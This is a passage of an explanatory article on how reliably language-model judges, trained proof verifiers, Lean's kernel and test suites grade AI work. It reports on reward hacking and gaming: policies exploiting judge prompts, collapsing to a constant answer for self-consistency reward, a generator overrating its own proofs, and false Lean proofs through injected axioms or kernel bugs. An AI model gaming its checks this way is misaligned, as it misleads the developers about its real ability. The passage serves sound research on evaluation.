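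On the 128-problem subset, a Qwen3-4B judge told to recompute the answer and reject it when in doubt had a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.719. When the judge had to write "My answer" and a number first, the FPR fell to 0.012, even though it could still see the policy's answer. With the policy's answer hidden, the FPR was also 0.012 on all 1,319 problems, and the judge still accepted 97 per cent of the right answers. A Llama judge improved similarly, and its discrimination rose from 0.08 to 0.91.

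The limit can also show whether a judge works independently. Qwen3-4B solves 93 per cent of the problems, so Zhou puts the highest possible FPR for an independent solver at about 0.07. The judge told to recompute had an FPR of 0.719, so the visible answer must have influenced its verdicts.

Zhou then used the new procedure as the training reward. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's FPR on the same problems rose from 0.65 to 0.89. The procedure prevented a false gain, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat. The procedure also worked with Gemma-3-12B as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the judge, with an FPR of about 0.005 in all three runs.

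Zhou attributes the improvement to having the judge solve the problem first, but the judge's extra reasoning may account for part of it. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could reason for 2,048. The main experiment has a similar imbalance between judge and policy. The judge's own answers were right 93 per cent of the time and the policy's 20 per cent, although both came from the same model. The remedy therefore brought back a large capability gap, because the judge reasoned and the policy did not. If the policy reasoned for as long as the judge, that gap would disappear, and it would be less safe to assume, as the remedy does, that the judge can solve the problem and makes different mistakes from the policy.

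### When the judge cannot solve the problem

On the programming tasks, having the judge answer first helped only judges that could write working programs. After best-of-16 selection, it reduced the inflation of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 0.38 to 0.23. The inflation of the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, rose from 0.59 to 0.64. Even a 14-billion-parameter judge still had an inflation of 0.23. Programs also can't be compared exactly, as the limit on FPR requires. Two correct programs can look very different, so the judge still has to decide whether the policy's program agrees with its own solution, and it can decide wrongly.

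Lin and colleagues found a similar threshold when they gave judges their own earlier answers as references. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, this worked better than ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. A judge below the threshold too often rejects a right answer because it differs from the judge's own wrong answer. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ between tasks.

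A formula in Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), *Competence, Not Accuracy*, combines the two assumptions. Suppose a judge always compares an answer with its own, is right with probability c, and repeats the policy's mistake with probability ρ when the policy is wrong. Then TPR is c and FPR is ρ, so

discrimination = c − ρ

On a multiple-choice question with k options, a judge whose mistakes are random has ρ = (1 − c)/(k − 1). Its discrimination is positive only if c exceeds 1/k, the accuracy of guessing. If the judge tends to choose the same wrong options as the policy, c must be even higher.

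Chen and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet as the judge of a smaller Claude model. On research-level mathematics questions with five options, Sonnet solved 27 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. When it scored a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher 49 per cent of the time (counting ties as half), no better than chance. On factual questions, it solved 57 per cent and scored the right answer higher 74 per cent of the time. Four open-weight judges showed the same contrast between the mathematics and factual questions.

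A developer who relies on these formulas also needs an accurate figure for c. On one science test, Sonnet was right on 84 per cent of the questions it finished within its token limit, but on only 63 per cent of all the questions.

A weaker judge may be enough when an answer can be checked without solving the problem. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. In one task, the policy had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7. Finding (7 × 3) − 2 takes some search, but checking it takes two steps of arithmetic. The judge saw only the text that the policy marked as its answer. Even so, the policy learned to exploit three of the four judging prompts tested. Training with the fourth prompt, which was the most explicit, closely matched the results of training with an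 exact checker, a gain of about 20 per cent.

Simonds and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge a policy that was better than it at integration. On a university integration competition, GPT-4o scored 42 per cent and the policy scored 50 per cent. The policy's score rose to 67 per cent, and the researchers checked the final answers by hand. The weaker judge could probably help because differentiating a proposed integral is much easier than finding it. These results support self-judging where answers are much easier to check than to find, though the three exploited prompts show that even an easy check has to be specified carefully.

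### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A judge that answers first may still share its mistakes with the policy, and most of all if it is a copy of the policy that reasons in the same way. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to some question. The judge's own answer then matches y with probability π(y), whether or not y is right. The expected pass rate is

p = Σ π(y)²

which is the chance that two independent attempts agree. The right answer does not appear in this formula, so the score measures only how consistent the model is.

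Suppose the model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, while the rest of its answers almost never repeat. The judge accepts the right answer with probability 0.3 and the common wrong one with probability 0.6. Training against a frozen copy of this judge would push the policy towards the common mistake. Its pass rate would rise from 0.45 to 0.60 while its accuracy on this question fell from 0.30 to zero. On questions where the right answer is the most common one, the same training would raise accuracy. The pass rate would rise on both kinds of question, but the overall effect on accuracy depends on the balance between them.

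Real training runs have shown both effects. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a mathematics model for agreeing with the most common of its own 32 answers. With two sets of training problems, the model improved about as much as one trained on the true answers. With a third, harder set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while the reward jumped. The model had begun to give almost the same final answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that gave 0 as its final answer to science problems whatever the question, and received full reward because all its attempts agreed. It answered 0 even on a problem where its working had correctly arrived at 68.4 grams.

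In both cases the current policy supplied the reference answer, so the judge's accuracy fell along with the policy's. Freezing the judge prevents this collapse by preserving its original accuracy, but it does not remove the mistakes the two models share from the start.

Models have trouble catching their own mistakes even when they haven't been trained on their own grading. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. It measured how much more often the answers a judge accepted were right than the policy's answers were overall. This gain was smallest when models checked their own work. Models that were better at solving the problems gained no more from checking themselves, and they accepted more of their own wrong answers. When one model checked another's work, it accepted a larger share of the wrong answers if the two models'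 solutions were more similar.

Lu and colleagues therefore recommend a judge from another family, but models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. To rely on a judge's independence, a developer has to measure how often the judge repeats the policy's mistakes, which requires knowing the right answers to some of the questions.

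### Training on the quality of moral arguments

Answering a question first helps little when there is no single right answer to compare against. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) studied such a case at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They hoped that training a model to argue well about moral dilemmas would also make it better at judging them. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that, as formally encoded, no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. Gemma-4 4B wrote eight arguments for each dilemma from the standpoint of a given ethical theory. The same model, updated throughout training, then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and its overall preferences supplied the reward.

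Before training, the judge agreed reasonably well with people. It compared 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, with each pair shown in both orders. When it chose the same argument both times, its choice was the one people rated higher in 78.5 per cent of cases, compared with 80.4 per cent for a model with 31 billion parameters. Where people's preferences were strongest, the smaller judge agreed with them in 93 per cent of cases.

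The researchers then tested the trained policy on separate moral questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whichever person tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The policy became more decisive and used "must" and "should" more often, which its judge rewarded. Its verdicts depended less on the order of the options, but they did not become more accurate or more independent of the user. The model itself scored how often the user's framing was accepted, and the 31-billion-parameter model confirmed the increase. The other three measures needed no judge. Four worked examples in the prompt also made verdicts more consistent without training, reducing the share that changed to 2.1 per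 cent, but they made the model accept the user's framing far more often.

Training also changed the judge. On the human-written arguments that it could decide both before and after training, it agreed with people about 82 per cent of the time in both cases. But the share of all pairs on which it gave no consistent preference rose from 34 to 47 per cent, which a check of accuracy on the decided pairs alone would have missed.

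The pattern recurred in two variants of the training, but each variant was run only once. No run used a frozen judge, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from self-judging and how much from simply rewarding argument quality. Nobody rated the trained policy's arguments by hand, so they may really have improved. If they did, the judge would have measured argument quality correctly, and the mistake would be treating its score as evidence of better moral judgement.

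## DeepSeekMath-V2: a trained proof grader used in training and in evaluation

A fixed judge is likely to fall behind a policy that keeps improving. DeepSeek tried to prevent this by improving the judge along with the policy. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes a language model that writes mathematical proofs and a trained judge, the *verifier*, that grades them.

The proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose, so a proof-checking program cannot check them. Many have no final answer to compare with a key, and faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. Having the judge write its own proof first would not help much, because correct proofs can differ too much to compare. So the judge has to decide whether each step of the argument holds.

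### Training the verifier

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems, mainly from olympiads and similar contests, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians gave each proof in a sample a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound but had small errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal error or gap. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to list a proof's faults and score it. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was v, the reward was 1 − |v − s|.

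With this reward alone, a verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score and inventing the faults. Experts therefore graded a sample of the verifier's reports, and Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a second judge, the *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the faults named in a report exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's grade. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average grade for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were as accurate as before. But the 0.96 is circular, because the meta-verifier that graded the reports had also supplied part of the reward.

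### Rewarding the proof writer

The policy, which Shao and colleagues call the *generator*, writes a proof and then a report on its own proof. They added the report because the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults in them. The reward is

R = 0.76·v + 0.24·(1 − |g − v|)·m

where v is the verifier's score for the proof, g is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's grade for the generator's report. Suppose the verifier scores a proof 0. The generator earns up to 0.24 if it admits that the proof fails, and nothing if it claims full marks. If the verifier scores the proof 1 and the generator agrees, the reward can reach 1.

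The generator therefore gains from reporting faults in its proof, but only faults that the verifier also finds. If both miss a fault, a wrong proof can earn the full reward.

### Replacing the human labels

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and took experts longer to find. Expert grading is slow in any case: for *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of automated grading on university-level proofs, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

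1. The verifier writes many separate reports on the same proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each report that names a fault several times. The report counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no valid fault turns up, it gets 1. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

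This procedure supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they do not quantify the agreement.

The procedure uses extra computation to keep the verifier able to find faults as the prover improves. If one report finds a certain fault with probability q, then n reports find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 99 per cent chance of finding it, the verifier needs 44 reports if q is 0.1 and 459 if q is 0.01. Training on the resulting labels can then teach the verifier to find in one report faults that used to take dozens.

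This works as long as the faults become harder to find but not impossible. If q is zero for some kind of fault, no number of reports will reveal it. The proof gets a label of 1, and the next round of training teaches the verifier to accept more proofs like it. Expert labels could have corrected this, but the last two rounds had none.

### Two kinds of evidence

Shao and colleagues tested the finished model partly with its own verifier and partly with human experts.

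| Test | What the graders saw | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house problems | Eight first attempts per problem | Final verifier, majority of 8 reports | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Proofs after repeated revision | Final verifier, majority of 32 reports | Scores rose with more revision |
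| IMO 2025 | Highest-scoring proof after a long search | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Same | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, part of another |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate contest | Same | Experts | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

In the search, the model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 reports on each proof. It then used the reports to revise the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds, and stopped once a proof had passed all 64 checks. The same model, the final generator, wrote and checked the proofs. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost at up to $3,000 per problem.

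The experts' grades are strong evidence that the model can produce excellent proofs, and some evidence that the verifier works. Across the three contests, the model fully solved 20 problems, and all 20 proofs had passed all 64 checks. A verifier that could not tell good proofs from bad ones would be very unlikely to select them. But even 20 correct proofs out of 20 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 14 per cent among accepted proofs. Shao and colleagues also say only that the generator "typically" identified the real faults in proofs of the problems it failed to solve.

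The margin by which DeepSeek's model outranks GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro remains untested, and only DeepSeek's model had trained against the verifier. Under the grading rules, a correct proof that omits details gets half marks, and one that cites a published result without proving it can't get full marks. DeepSeek's generator had learned to write for these rules. Suppose it and a rival are each right 60 per cent of the time. If the verifier accepts 95 per cent of the generator's correct proofs and 20 per cent of its wrong ones, but 80 and 10 per cent of the rival's, the generator scores 65 per cent and the rival 52, a 13-point lead even though both are right equally often.

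The experts' grades also don't cover the typical proof, because they read only the best one from each search. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside evaluation of single attempts on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, averaged over three attempts per problem and judged by Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 57.9 per cent, compared with 43.1 for gpt-oss-120b and 58.7 for Gemini 3 Pro itself. DeepSeekMath-V2's ordinary proofs are therefore good too. But the comparison didn't include GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it can't confirm DeepSeekMath-V2's margin over them on the 91 problems.

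Results on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench suggest how far off a related judge can be. DeepSeek's experts gave the model's best proofs 61.9 per cent. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that another DeepSeek model, V3.2-Speciale, gave them an average grade of 73.8 per cent, 11.9 points above the experts' score. Combining the same judge's grades by a different rule gave 57.7 per cent, so the choice of rule alone moved the score by 16 points.

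All these scores date from late 2025. In 2026 Dang and colleagues reached 87.6 per cent on the same harder half with an untuned Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $9 per problem, although the grading was automatic. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that a system of openly released NVIDIA models earned a gold-medal score from the official graders at IMO 2026. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) note in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that frontier models now also settle open research problems.

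### Finding a fault and confirming one

DeepSeek's method assumes that confirming a named fault is easier than finding one, which is plausible. If the verifier reports that an induction fails at n = 2, the meta-verifier only has to check that case, whereas the verifier had to find the faulty step among many others.

However, the meta-verifier only checks faults that the verifier has already reported. It raises the TPR by keeping correct proofs from being rejected for invented faults. It does not directly catch wrong proofs in which the verifier found no fault, and those inflate the score. It helps indirectly by making strict grading workable. If most invented faults have been filtered out, a proof can be rejected on a few confirmed reports without many correct proofs being rejected too.

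Finding the faults remains difficult. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad and had experts grade the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the models stayed below 0.70. Without either, as in DeepSeek's case, the best model reached 0.53. Taking the most common of 16 grades was only about 5 per cent better than using a single grade. The test set is small, but its errors did not come from training against any of these judges.

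Naik and colleagues had six models accept or reject human-graded proofs. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their true positive and true negative rates, ranged from about 77 to 88 per cent. Some missed errors by repeating the flawed step and endorsing it, and others by supplying a missing argument themselves and giving the proof credit for it. Greater mathematical ability may not prevent the second kind of mistake, since a model that is better at mathematics can fill more gaps.

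One of the smaller models, gpt-oss-120b, found 137 of 140 known errors with twelve specialised prompts, compared with 108 with the strictest prompt alone. The specialised prompts also made it reject more correct proofs, up to 37 per cent of them.

### How much 64 checks add

Let c be the probability that a single check accepts a particular wrong proof. The proof passes k fresh checks with probability cᵏ. If a rule requires all k checks to accept, its FPR is the average of cᵏ over the policy's wrong proofs. With 64 checks, a wrong proof with c = 0.9 passes about once in 850 attempts, one with c = 0.99 passes 53 per cent of the time, and one with c = 1 always passes. Repeating the check therefore filters out wrong proofs that the verifier sometimes rejects, but not those it almost never rejects.

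*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua et al., 2026) reports data that show how large this effect can be. GPT-5.6-luna checked each solution to university-level exercises eight times, with access to a reference solution. Experts who did not know its verdicts graded 600 of the solutions.

| Checks that found no error | Share of all solutions | Accepted by experts |
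|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 68.4% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 2.8% |

These figures imply that experts would reject about 51 per cent of the solutions, and that a single check accepts at most 32 per cent of those. About one in 14 of these wrong solutions passed all eight checks, whereas at most one in about 9,000 would have if the checks were independent. The extra checks were still useful, since 91 per cent of solutions with no objections were right, compared with 68 per cent of those with a single objection.

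DeepSeek's checks are probably less independent than these. In each round the generator starts from the verifier's checkpoint, and from the second round on the verifier starts from a checkpoint that combines proof writing and grading. The generator also learns to fix every fault it can find before it finishes a proof, so the remaining faults are mostly ones it cannot detect. The search then uses the same model to check for those faults 64 times.

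Dang and colleagues call this trap a "cognitive well", in which repeated revision settles on a wrong proof that the grader accepts. Their main example is an earlier system by Huang and Yang, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote and graded the proofs. On 28 of 30 hard problems, its final proof got full marks in five separate checks, yet most of these proofs were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues attribute this to a loophole in the grading instructions. One solution passed five checks in a row even though Gemini had written in it that it was incomplete. DeepSeek's verifier had far more training in grading proofs, so its failure rate may be much lower.

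Checking proofs with different models seems to help more than repeating checks with the same one. Moshkov and colleagues tested three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra as verifiers on 300 proofs. A jury of three outside models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, decided which proofs were right. One version, checking each proof eight times, accepted eight wrong proofs. Eight checks by a second version caught six of these, while eight by the third caught only two. Two of the wrong proofs passed all 24 checks. One had a minor flaw, but a counterexample refutes the result stated in the other.

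### Error rates and strict rules

The table gives error rates from these studies, converted to the same definitions. Each study used different proofs, so small differences between rows mean little. Dang and colleagues counted a proof as correct if it scored 6 or 7 points out of 7.

| Study | Judge and rule | Reference solution | Truth set by | Wrong proofs accepted (FPR) | Right proofs rejected |
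|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, strict instructions | No | Experts | 17.2% | 26.1% |
| Dang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, the benchmark's instructions | Yes | Experts | 31.7% | 6.2% |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-5.6-luna, 8 of 8 | Yes | Experts | about 7% | about 21% |
| Moshkov and colleagues | Two Nemotron versions, 16 of 16 | No | Jury of models | 1.1% | 81.3% |
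| Moshkov and colleagues | Same, at least 14 of 16 | No | Jury of models | 17.0% | 59.4% |

Two other studies support unanimous rules. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, found that acceptances were most reliable when three cheap judges had to agree, although human graders still failed 14.5 per cent of the accepted proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier trained, like DeepSeek's, with a reward from a meta-verifier. It outperformed GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs under a rule that required eight checks to agree.

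A strict rule suits a search because wrongly accepting a proof ends the search, while wrongly rejecting one only adds computation. When the rule is used to measure quality, it leaves little room for false gains through the FPR but a lot through the TPR. The strictest panel in the table accepts only 19 per cent of correct proofs, so a policy that is right half the time would score about 10 per cent. If the policy then learned to write its correct proofs in a way that doubled their acceptance rate, its score would rise to about 19 per cent even though it produced no more correct proofs than before.

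### Other policies trained with proof graders

Qu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, first on proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2 and then by reinforcement learning with gpt-oss-20b as the judge. They used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge for testing. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 33.3 to 44.9 per cent on one collection of proof problems, but only from 39.5 to 40.0 per cent on IMO-ProofBench. Gemini 3 Pro had also written the marking schemes used in training, so it was not a fully independent judge. An experienced human grader read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the model had learned to exploit the judge. Gemini was occasionally a little more generous than the human grader, and the two disagreed substantially on one problem.

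Moshkov and colleagues trained one of their models with DeepSeek's reward, without its self-assessment part. During training, the reward and GPT-5.5's grades on separate problems both rose quickly, which suggests a real improvement. At IMO 2026, their system's internal verifier scored its proofs at about 32 out of 42, and an outside jury of three models later gave about the same score. The official graders awarded 30. The whole difference came from the system's two hardest problems, which the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a blind spot that the internal verifier shares with the jury, although the jury's models came from three other companies.

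## Proof checkers and test suites: judges that run the answer

DeepSeek's verifier has to judge whether each step of a proof holds. If the policy writes its proof in a formal language, a simple program can check every step against fixed rules, which requires no mathematical skill. The verification gap is then at its widest. Test suites for software work similarly. They run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Unlike a proof checker, which covers the whole proof, a test suite checks only a sample of the program's behavior.

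### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A statement in Lean is a *type*, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean's *kernel*, a comparatively small program, works out the type of the expression from its parts and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement.

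Everything outside the proof checker's kernel can be unreliable, including the search procedures that help users find proofs and any language model that writes the code. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel has to reject bad proofs on its own, whatever produced them. The kernel therefore doesn't need to be cleverer than the prover.

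### Training and testing with the same checker

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write Lean proofs with Lean as its judge. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about 1 million ordinary problems into Lean, and the general training used about 80 million formal problems. Wrong translations do little harm at this stage, because the system can still learn from a valid proof of a mistranslated problem.

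For a hard problem, AlphaProof also trained on the problem itself and on variants of it. This is harmless with Lean as the judge, because a proof is valid however the policy found it. It would be an extreme form of circular evaluation if the judge were a language model. Together with a geometry system, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that Nature Asia (2025) equates with a silver medal.

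A sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is zero and the score can rise only if the policy proves more of the formal statements. The kernel also accepts every valid formal proof, given enough time and memory, so TPR is 1 and the pass rate equals θ. The score can still understate a policy's mathematical ability, because the policy gets no credit for a proof it finds but fails to express in Lean.

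Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a larger example, a proof that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Lean's checks guided the work throughout, and Lean also certified the result. Building the finished proof takes just under six hours on a 96-core machine and requires no knowledge of number theory.

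Mathematicians have largely accepted this kind of evidence. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five journals accepted articles based on Lean proofs from Axiom Math's system. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster announced three results on fluid equations in September 2026 but held back a fourth because its Lean verification had not finished.

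### What acceptance certifies

If the kernel has no bugs, a proof it accepts establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's rules and the axioms used in the proof. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, relies on three standard axioms. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean with these axioms proves exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as standard set theory does with one added assumption, that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist.

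A proof checker's certificate does not establish that the formal statement matches what its author meant, that the proof adds no axioms of its own, or that the kernel works correctly. All three have gone wrong in practice or in deliberate demonstrations.

### When the formal statement says something else

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but nobody could prove it, so an attempt at a proof would expose the mistake.

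A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built such a statement from Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers gives 0 when the true result is negative. A condition such as p + q − n = 0 therefore holds whenever p + q is at most n, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even n from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. Evaluating the statement at n = 20 revealed the flaw, because 3 and 3 satisfy the condition but don't add up to 20.

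A successful proof is therefore evidence against only one kind of misstatement. The classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom Math announced in October 2026, is the theorem that every such group belongs to a certain list. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition accidentally left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and have no proof. But if a definition was loose enough to cover extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof.

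The Fermat proof largely avoids this problem because its final statement is one line long and uses only basic definitions from Mathlib. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that people wrote that line and Claude wrote the rest. The tool *comparator* then confirmed that the proof established exactly the statement in a separate reference file, using only the standard axioms. Mistakes in the intermediate statements could therefore waste time without weakening the result. For example, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove it.

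This suggests that when Lean is the judge, someone other than the policy should write the formal statements. If the examiners write them in advance and a share m are wrong, training cannot inflate the score by more than m. If the policy translates the problems itself, there is no such limit, because it can earn the reward by turning hard problems into easy statements.

Readers can also be wrong about which statement has been proved. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. In the Xena post, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorems, and reading the formal statements was enough to find the difference.

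Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, criticise a different mismatch. OpenAI had published a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. The paper argues that the two proofs do not correspond. That would not undermine the theorem, which needs only one valid proof of a correct formal statement, but the Lean proof would then be no evidence that the written proof is right. The same problem can arise with a policy whose job is to write proofs for people, because Lean can certify a formal version while the written version contains an error.

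Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than any problem a program can solve in general. A language model can help compare the prose with the formal statement, but this reintroduces a fallible judge. The comparison is usually much easier than checking the proof, at least when the statement is short.

### Extra axioms and bugs in the kernel

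*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains how the security company Trail of Bits produced a very short false proof of the theorem in Lean. Lean lets a proof run a compiled program and adopt the result as an additional axiom. Trail of Bits found that the compiled version of one text function could disagree with its mathematical definition. When the function was used to extract one byte at an extremely large position in a text, the compiled version returned the whole text, but the definition gave an empty one. Together, these results implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, can be proved from that contradiction.

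The contradiction entered as an axiom, so the kernel had not failed. A command that lists a proof's axioms showed the extra one beside the standard three. A developer who trains a policy with Lean can therefore block this route by rejecting any proof that uses an axiom outside a fixed list.

A bug in the kernel is harder to guard against. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. The disproof used no extra axioms. Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", a statement no sound system can prove. De Moura and his colleagues had a fix ready within an hour.

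The false proof had also passed nanoda, a second kernel that a different programmer wrote in a different language. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers and said he knew of no case of one catching an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura replied that the proof needed two unrelated bugs. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed, but Kumar had used a week-old version. An OpenAI researcher then used an AI system to search for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all those he found.

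De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One has a formal proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, provided that the underlying set theory is consistent. Another is that kernel translated into a different programming language, so that a bug in one compiler is unlikely to affect both. To get credit for a false proof, a policy would have to get it past all of them. This is a much better panel than the language models that shared each other's mistakes on school mathematics, because every kernel applies the same exact rules and any disagreement reveals a bug.

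The Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends comparator for both. This grouping makes sense because a policy that hits a kernel bug by accident can learn to exploit it.

### Tests and the people who maintain the code

A *unit test* runs part of a program on a given input and checks the result. Passing shows that the program behaves correctly in the cases tested. Some behaviour goes untested because there are too many possible inputs, and some qualities, such as readability, are hard to test.

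Code can pass every test and still not be ready to use. In *Research Update* (2025), the research organisation METR gave 18 tasks from two open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent did not see the tests, and 38 per cent of its attempts passed them (plus or minus 19 points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of the patches (proposed code changes) and judged that none was ready to use, although four had passed every test. One of those four did not implement the core function correctly, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers guessed that the passing patches needed another 26 minutes of work on average, compared with 1.3 hours for a person to do a task from scratch.

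METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) followed with a larger comparison. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems, each with tests that check whether a patch solves it. For METR's study, four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The reviewers did not know which patches came from people and which from AI.

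Maintainers are inconsistent judges. METR also showed them human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The models' test scores were still on average 24 points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, and maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

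Maintainers rejected many of the passing patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem, so not all of the rejected half were wrong. The tests therefore inflate the score less if θ is the share of patches that work than if it is the share that a maintainer would accept. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments, and newer models may do better.

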